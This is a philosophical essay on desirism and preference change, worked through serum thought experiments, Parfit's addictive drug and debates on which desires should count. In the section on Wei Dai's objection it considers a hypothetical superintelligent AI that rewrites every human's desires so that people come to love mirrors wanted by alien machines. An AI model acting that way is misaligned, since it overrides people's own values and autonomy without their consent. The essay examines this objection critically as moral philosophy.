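Alph could have considered what Bett would want after each injection. He would still have chosen the blue serum over the red, because the two men would spend a total of twenty hours doing what they want with the blue serum and at most ten with the red. But he might have rejected the third serum, because Bett would have a strong desire to be free of pain that would go unfulfilled all day.

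Future desires are hard to use as a general standard, though, because the maker's choice determines what they will be. If each serum is judged by the desires it produces, the serum that makes Bett want the stones to be hard will do very well. We could instead let future desires count only against a choice, so that makers should avoid creating a desire they can see will be thwarted. That would rule out the third serum and the nanny devoted to Jack and Jill, without requiring anyone to create easily satisfied desires. But it shares a problem with the debt model: almost any life worth having includes some desires that the makers can expect to be disappointed. The rule would need to allow desires whose disappointment the new agent could live with.

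A maker like Alph also needs a reason to follow this restriction, which may come partly from what the new agent can do. Fyfe notes that if Alph kept the gathered stones from Bett, Bett's desire to scatter them would give him a reason to kill Alph if he could. Alph therefore has a reason to avoid frustrating Bett, but only while Bett is strong enough to be dangerous or useful. Like Kip's Group A, Alph has no such reason to consider someone who can't affect him.

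In a real society, other people would have to live with the new agent too. A nanny that cared only about Jack and Jill might push other children out of their way, so the neighbours have reason to demand that its makers also give it an aversion to hurting people. Many of the neighbours would also hate to see anyone made to suffer, and could condemn a maker who used the third serum. Makers can therefore learn a good deal from Fyfe's theory about what to create, if the people around them already have such desires and the makers' own desires don't change.

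Makers also decide whether the new agent's desires can change. If all the desires were fixed, praise and blame would not affect them. Alph needs only a steady supply of scattered stones, so he might prefer a Bett who never changes. The neighbours would have more reason to want a Bett they could teach, because no maker can foresee everything that a fixed desire will lead Bett to do.

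## What the standard is when every desire can be changed

In desirism, a malleable desire is good if it tends to fulfil other desires, called base desires. The base desires need to stay the same while people judge by them. People deciding what a new agent should want can usually rely on their own desires to do so. When Ana's town asks whether to encourage an aversion to theft, for example, the base desires include her wish to ride home and the shopkeeper's wish to keep his fruit. Both could change eventually, but nothing anyone says about theft this week is likely to change them, so the town can treat them as settled.

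In *Desirism Book Part 0017 Introducing Bett* (2016), Fyfe promises to argue that morality requires only agents with intentions, some malleable desires, and rewards and punishments that can mould those desires. Human beings meet these conditions, and many of their desires are hard to change. But an agent that could change every desire, including its own, would have no settled desires by which to judge the others.

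### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai described an agent of this kind in his 2011 exchange with Muehlhauser. A superintelligent AI could change its own desires and those of everyone on Earth, so all of them are malleable from its point of view. But aliens might also have built superintelligent AIs whose desires ours could not change. If morality consists in promoting malleable desires that tend to fulfil other desires, our AI might have to remake human desires to suit the alien AIs. Dai hoped that desirism did not imply this. Muehlhauser replied that the theory mainly explains human moral concepts, which left open whether it does.

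Suppose the alien machines want to cover the Earth in mirrors. Our AI can't talk them out of it, but it can make every human love mirrors, and then nobody's desires would conflict.

On Fyfe's account, the AI has a reason to remake us only if doing so would serve one of its own desires. But this doesn't answer Dai. Under desirism, Ben's theft is wrong even though he has no reason to refrain, so remaking us could be right even if the AI has no reason to do it.

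A better reply is that malleable desires can be base desires too. Ana's wish to ride home counts against the theft even if we could persuade her to enjoy walking, and our dislike of living among mirrors counts against the mirrors even if the AI could remove it. But this depends on when we count the desires. Billions of people would hate the mirrors before the change, and their desires weigh against those of the alien machines, but nobody would hate the mirrors afterwards. Fyfe's definition of a good desire doesn't specify whether to count the desires people have before the change or after it. This seldom matters when people influence each other by praise and blame, because they can change only a few desires at a time, but it matters a great deal in the case of Dai's AI.

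### A tie between two gatherers

We can make the problem more exact by imagining a serum that can change the desire of Fyfe's stone-gatherer Alph or his companion Bett. Each man will want either to gather stones or to scatter them for ten hours a day. As before, they work at the same speed and share the work equally if they want the same job.

| Alph wants | Bett wants | Alph does what he wants | Bett does what he wants | Total |
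|---|---|---|---|---|
| To gather | To gather | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| To scatter | To scatter | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| To gather | To scatter | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| To scatter | To gather | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |

Complementary desires produce twice as much fulfilment as matching ones, but there are two ways to assign them, and both produce the same amount. If Alph wants to gather, Bett's desire to scatter is good because it helps to fulfil Alph's, and Alph's is good because it helps to fulfil Bett's. The same would be true if they exchanged desires. We can therefore use this standard to judge whether their desires fit together, but not to decide which of them should want to gather.

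Some ties are harmless, and Alph and Bett could settle them by tossing a coin. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, for example, as long as they all choose the same one. But drivers have reason to agree on a side because they already want to avoid collisions. If Alph and Bett have no desires until the serum gives them some, neither has any reason to prefer the last two rows to the first two. A utilitarian could say that twenty hours of fulfilment is better than ten, but Fyfe can't, because he denies that fulfilment has value in itself. He can say only that once one man wants something, that man has a reason to want the other to have a complementary desire.

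### Desires that are already satisfied

Suppose the serum can also make a man want the stones to be hard, as they already are. If both men have this desire instead of the others, it is fulfilled throughout the working day, for a total of twenty hours, which equals the best result in the table. If we also count the time they are asleep, the total rises to forty-eight.

The desire also takes up no time, so the men could have it alongside complementary desires about gathering and scattering. That would bring the total for the working day to forty hours. Making them both want the sky to be above the ground would add another twenty. A theory that counts total fulfilment therefore favours desires that are fulfilled without any effort at least as much as the desires that give the men something to do.

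*Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains why preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences, faces this problem. A preference is satisfied when it matches the world, and we can make them match by changing either one.

*The Desire Machine* imagines minor brain surgery that makes you want everything that happens. You would never be frustrated again, but you would also lose any motivation to act. The paper reaches this unattractive result by a series of reasonable steps. If you could acquire a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, and nothing else favoured either, it would seem sensible to choose woodworking because you could do it. But if desires are better when they are easier to satisfy, the best ones are those already satisfied, so you should want whatever happens.

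This conclusion does not follow directly from Fyfe's definition. He would not call wanting the stones to be hard good, because it doesn't help to fulfil any other desire, but it doesn't thwart any either. If the serum left both men with this desire and no others, neither would have a reason to change anything, and their desire would not be bad under desirism. Alph's love of gathering would have given him a reason to refuse the injection, but he no longer has that love. To object to the injection now, we would have to say that a desire can still count after it has gone.

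### Desires that support one another

Desires can also tend to fulfil one another and still be repugnant. Suppose the owners in a slave society have the serum and use it to make their slaves want to be owned, to be sold away from their children, and to die when they are too old to work. The owners' desire to own people and the slaves' desire to be owned now tend to fulfil each other, so each group has reason to praise the other. By Fyfe's definition both desires are good, and if one of the slaves began to want freedom, everyone around him would have reason to condemn that desire.

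Fyfe's answer to the thousand sadists does not work here, because it relied on a conflict between the sadists' desires and their victim's. The owners' serum can remove any conflicting desires, so a desirist has no conflict to resolve.

*The Desire Machine* raises a similar problem about a single person. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted his other desires. Someone with no desires also has a coherent set, although we think it would be better for him to care about something. So if coherence is the only standard, we will have to approve of some very bad sets of desires, and of having no desires at all.

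Fyfe could say that the contented slaves horrify us because we learned our desires among people who would hate to be owned. That may well be true, but then we are judging the slaves' situation by our own desires, and someone who didn't share them could use a different standard.

### Judging a change by present desires

One way to settle the standard is to judge every change by the desires people have before it. Suppose Alph and Bett both love gathering, and somebody proposes to turn Bett into a scatterer. After the change, the two men together would spend twenty hours a day doing what they then wanted, up from ten. But Alph would gather for ten hours and Bett for none, whereas each now gathers for five. Their present desires would be fulfilled for ten hours either way, so by this standard the change is no improvement. Making both men want only that the stones be hard would be much worse,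 because they would stop gathering altogether. The slaves' wish for freedom would also count in full when judging whether to give them the serum.

Rawls gave a reason to want a restriction like this. In a 1982 essay that *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* quotes, he complained that some theories reduce us to "bare persons", who would be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and would abandon the people and causes they were attached to, whenever this promised greater overall satisfaction.

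The same post adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and his life is going well. He can take a pill that would make him want only to learn about the world. He would then leave Sam and his friends and spend his days happily reading science, and he would be more satisfied over his lifetime. If greater satisfaction is always better for him, he should take the pill. The post argues that taking it would be worse for him if he prefers to honour his attachments. The desires that make the pill look worthwhile would exist only if he took it, so it is hard to see why he should care about satisfying them.

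In *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), Brian Barry replied to Rawls that a desire-based theory of value need only hold that it is good for people to get what they actually want. It need not also hold that giving them new wants and satisfying those is good. Philosophers now call this the reactive view. On the opposing, proactive view, acquiring a new desire that will be satisfied makes you better off. Both are views about well-being, but a desire-based morality has to make a similar choice about which desires to count.

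The proactive view is right about some ordinary cases. If you introduce a friend to chess and she comes to love it, you seem to have benefited her, even though she had no desire to play before. The view can also explain why death is bad for a newborn. A newborn has no desires about its adult life, but it would have acquired many if it had lived, and some would have been satisfied.

The reactive view is more attractive when somebody produces a desire just to satisfy it, but it is hard to state. Suppose a hypnotist makes Ana want a harmonica. We may think this does her no good, but now that she wants one, it is good for her to get it. So we can't simply ignore desires that come from hypnosis. And if you had known the hypnotist's plan but couldn't stop him, you could have benefited Ana by ordering a harmonica in advance. So we can't ignore future desires either. If we did, we would also have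 to say that a young man who doesn't care about his old age gains nothing by saving for it.

We might instead count only the desires people have in the actual world. If the hypnotist leaves Ana alone, we can then say that hypnotising her would not have benefited her, because she actually has no desire for a harmonica. But if he does hypnotise her, we have to say that a harmonica would have benefited her even if he had left her alone and she had never wanted one, which is hard to believe.

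A more promising version lets the answer depend on who is judging. The hypnotist, when deciding whether to create the desire, should not count its satisfaction as a benefit, but you should, because you can't control whether Ana will have the desire. This gives the right answer about the harmonica you ordered, but it makes how well Ana's life goes depend on who is judging and when. Oddly, it also means that if Ana can't control what the hypnotist does, she should regard his giving her a satisfied desire as a benefit, while he should not.

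The philosopher Dale Dorsey tried to avoid these problems by restricting people's reasons without changing the account of well-being. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, discusses Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one set of tests left to take. She could instead take a pill that would replace this desire with an equally strong desire to be a pilot on Earth, which she already is. She would get what she wanted either way, so she would seem equally well off. Dorsey thinks she still has more reason to take the tests, because reasons of self-interest come from what she already wants.

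Yu objects that Dorsey leaves people with no reason of self-interest to change their desires, even when the change would make them much better off. For example, a man who longs to be taller can't change his height, so he would be better off wanting the height he has. *The Desire Machine* raises a related worry. People tend to bring about what they want, so if you lose a desire, you become less likely to do what it favours. Judged by your present desires, then, almost any change in them looks like a mistake, including a child's growing out of wanting to be an astronaut.

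This worry is less serious if we consider all of someone's present desires together. The short man probably also wants to stop feeling miserable, so he can have a reason to give up his longing. Yu uses such further desires to explain Faith's case. Faith probably wants to keep the desires central to her identity, to live a meaningful life, and to avoid having her mind changed artificially, and the pill would frustrate these desires.

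Present desires can guide any agent that has some, but they will guide different agents differently. The man who loves Sam has reason to refuse the pill, and alien machines that want mirrors have reason to make us want them too. If we count everyone's present desires, human desires count against the mirrors, but we don't yet have a method for weighing them against the machines' desires. An agent with no desires gets no guidance. We can expect familiar moral advice only for agents who start with desires like ours.

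### Judging by desires nobody can change

Another possibility is to take as base desires only those that no one can change, and to adapt more flexible desires to them. This is fairly sensible among human beings, since praise and blame won't stop people from minding hunger or severe pain.

But whether a desire can change depends on who is trying to change it. A parent can use praise, a surgeon might one day use an operation, and Dai's AI could do far more than either. The more powerful the agent, the fewer desires it would have to respect. Dai's objection is strongest against this reading of desirism, under which human desires would count for nothing and the alien machines' desires would decide everything, just because our AI can't change them.

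Using fixed desires as the only standard for judging other desires would also reward people for making their desires permanent. Suppose a sadist takes a serum that fixes his sadism for life. Fyfe already holds that morality does not apply to fixed desires, so he would have to stop blaming the sadist. The sadism would also become part of the standard, so other people would have to judge their own compassion by whether it suited him.

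There may also be too few fixed desires to support a morality. In *On some difficulties* (1982), the economist Frank Hahn considers how utilitarians should choose between policies that change what people prefer. Utilitarians would like to rely on ultimate preferences that stay the same through social and economic change, but Hahn sees no compelling reason to think that people have such preferences about a large enough range of things. He also thinks nobody could find out what people would prefer before they belonged to any society, which some economists appeal to.

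This standard can guide any agent that encounters at least one desire it can't change. If an agent could change every desire in the universe, there would be no standard left. Even when some desires are fixed, the guidance is worth following only if those desires are like our aversion to pain and nobody has much power to change the rest.

### Parfit's drug and desires about desires

People also have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't, and we might use the second desire to judge the first.

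In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. You will have plenty of the drug, so you can fulfil the desire at once. The injections don't feel good or bad, and the rest of your life stays as it is.

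You would probably prefer not to be an addict, and you might always regret becoming one. But the drug does little harm, so this preference may be far weaker than each morning's craving. On what Parfit calls a summative theory, we weight desires by their strength, then add the fulfilled ones and subtract the unfulfilled ones. If each craving has a strength of ten and each day's regret a strength of two, a year of addiction adds 3,650 and subtracts 730. The theory implies that Parfit does you a large favour by making you an addict, which he finds implausible.

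He considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This would exclude the cravings, but it would also exclude the strong desire of someone in great pain for it to stop, which plainly matters. The person in pain would prefer not to have that desire, because if he didn't mind the state he was in, it wouldn't be painful. If we ignored his desire, we would have to say that being in great pain can't be bad for him.

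Parfit thinks it is better to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, both before the injection and after it. You already considered the morning cravings in forming this preference, so we don't need to count them separately. Parfit also imagines a choice between fifty wonderful years and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. If we add up the desires that each life fulfils, the second will eventually have the higher total, but he would probably prefer the first if he considered each life as a whole. Judging in the same way, most people would reject a life spent wanting the stones to be hard, however many hours of fulfilment it contained.

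This is probably the best of these standards for human beings. It lets the smoker change his desires if he wants to, and it gives most of us grounds to refuse the desire machine. But an agent that could change every desire could change our global preferences too. The addict in Parfit's example still wishes he weren't addicted. A stronger drug might make him glad, when he considered his life as a whole, that he had become an addict. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* stipulates that its pill raises every general measure of satisfaction, so global preferences alone can't explain why the man should refuse it.

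Parfit discusses a milder conflict of this kind. He could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he wouldn't regret either choice. He suggests comparing how strong his preference would be in each case. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, *King Lear* gives him a better evening. This is a reasonable way to compare evenings, but if we use it to judge changes in people's desires, we will favour whichever change makes them most glad afterwards. That change could be a serum that makes us want only that the stones be hard, and makes us overjoyed to be like that.

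Hahn has a similar doubt about what he calls preferences over preferences. Someone might rank the selves he could become, and agree to hypnosis to lose his taste for cigarettes. But society can influence this ranking too. People in one society might prefer to have the tastes of a soldier, and people in another those of a scholar. Hahn also expects educated and uneducated people to disagree about the value of educated tastes, so a government would have to choose whose ranking to use before it could use one to decide how much to spend on education. We could ask which rankings people would prefer to have, but Dai's AI could change those preferences as well.

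Global preferences can also be repugnant. Parfit imagines someone who knows all the alternatives and would most prefer a life in which he secretly causes other people as much pain as he can. If only global preferences count, that is the best life for him. Parfit doubts that it is an adequate defence to say that no real person who knew the facts would want this, because anyone who says so concedes that the theory gives the wrong answer in the imagined case. A desirist who dismisses the contented slaves as unrealistic would make the same concession.

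Many agents have no desires about their desires. Alph wants to gather stones and has no opinion about what kind of person to be, so this standard gives him no guidance. Idealising desires is another possible remedy, but a coherent Caligula would still be cruel. Global preferences can guide agents who care about their lives as a whole, but they support something like ordinary morality only if those agents care about much the same things as we do.

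### Results that hold for every distribution

We might not have to choose base desires if some conclusions hold whichever ones we choose. Hahn describes such a case. A company with a monopoly advertises its product, and the advertising changes people's tastes. If the government wants to limit the advertising, it is unclear whether to judge the result by the tastes people have now or by those they would have afterwards. The economists Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman showed that, in their model, a small cut in advertising leaves consumers better off by both standards. They did not have to compare welfare under one set of tastes with welfare under the other.

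Hahn thinks this method will fail in many other cases. If a government redistributes income and this changes what people value, whether the policy is good may well depend on whether we judge it by their old preferences or their new ones.

We saw the same idea in faithlessgod's suggestion that moral claims should hold however desires are distributed in a population. By that standard, an aversion to crushing stones is good in the world of stones, since both men need stones no matter which one gathers and which scatters. They could agree to encourage it before knowing which job each would want. But if Bett might want gravel, the aversion could thwart his desire, and it no longer meets the standard.

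No desire is good in every possible population. In a population whose only desire was that nobody be kind, for example, a kind person would thwart what everyone wanted. We could invent a similar population for any other desire.

A more modest approach is to look for things that are useful to people with very different aims. Rawls asks what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own aims or their place in society. He assumes that they would all want more of certain "primary goods", such as liberties and income. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the method requires these goods to be neutral between people's preferences but can't guarantee that they are. Income, for example, is more useful to an art collector than to a hermit, and useless to someone who wants only that the stones be hard.

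We can get more definite results if we consider only populations whose members, like us, feel pain, depend on one another, and have plans that other people can ruin. They would probably have reason to promote aversions to lying and killing however much they differed about music, work or religion, so we don't have to decide which of their tastes are right. But these results apply only to agents with these features, and may not apply to Dai's alien machines, which might need nothing from anyone.

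*The Desire Machine* recommends giving up the idea that desires alone set the standard. It proposes that satisfying a desire does you more good the more fitting the desire is, meaning the more desirable its object is. Someone who leaves the machine wanting every injustice in the world gains little when those injustices happen, because they are not worth wanting. What is fitting can vary between agents; for example, a dog can fittingly want dog food, although its owner can't. We could use this standard to criticise what the slave owners did, and perhaps to advise an agent that had no desires yet. But the standard depends on facts about what is worth wanting, which hold regardless of what an agent actually wants, so a morality that relied on it would no longer be purely desire-based.
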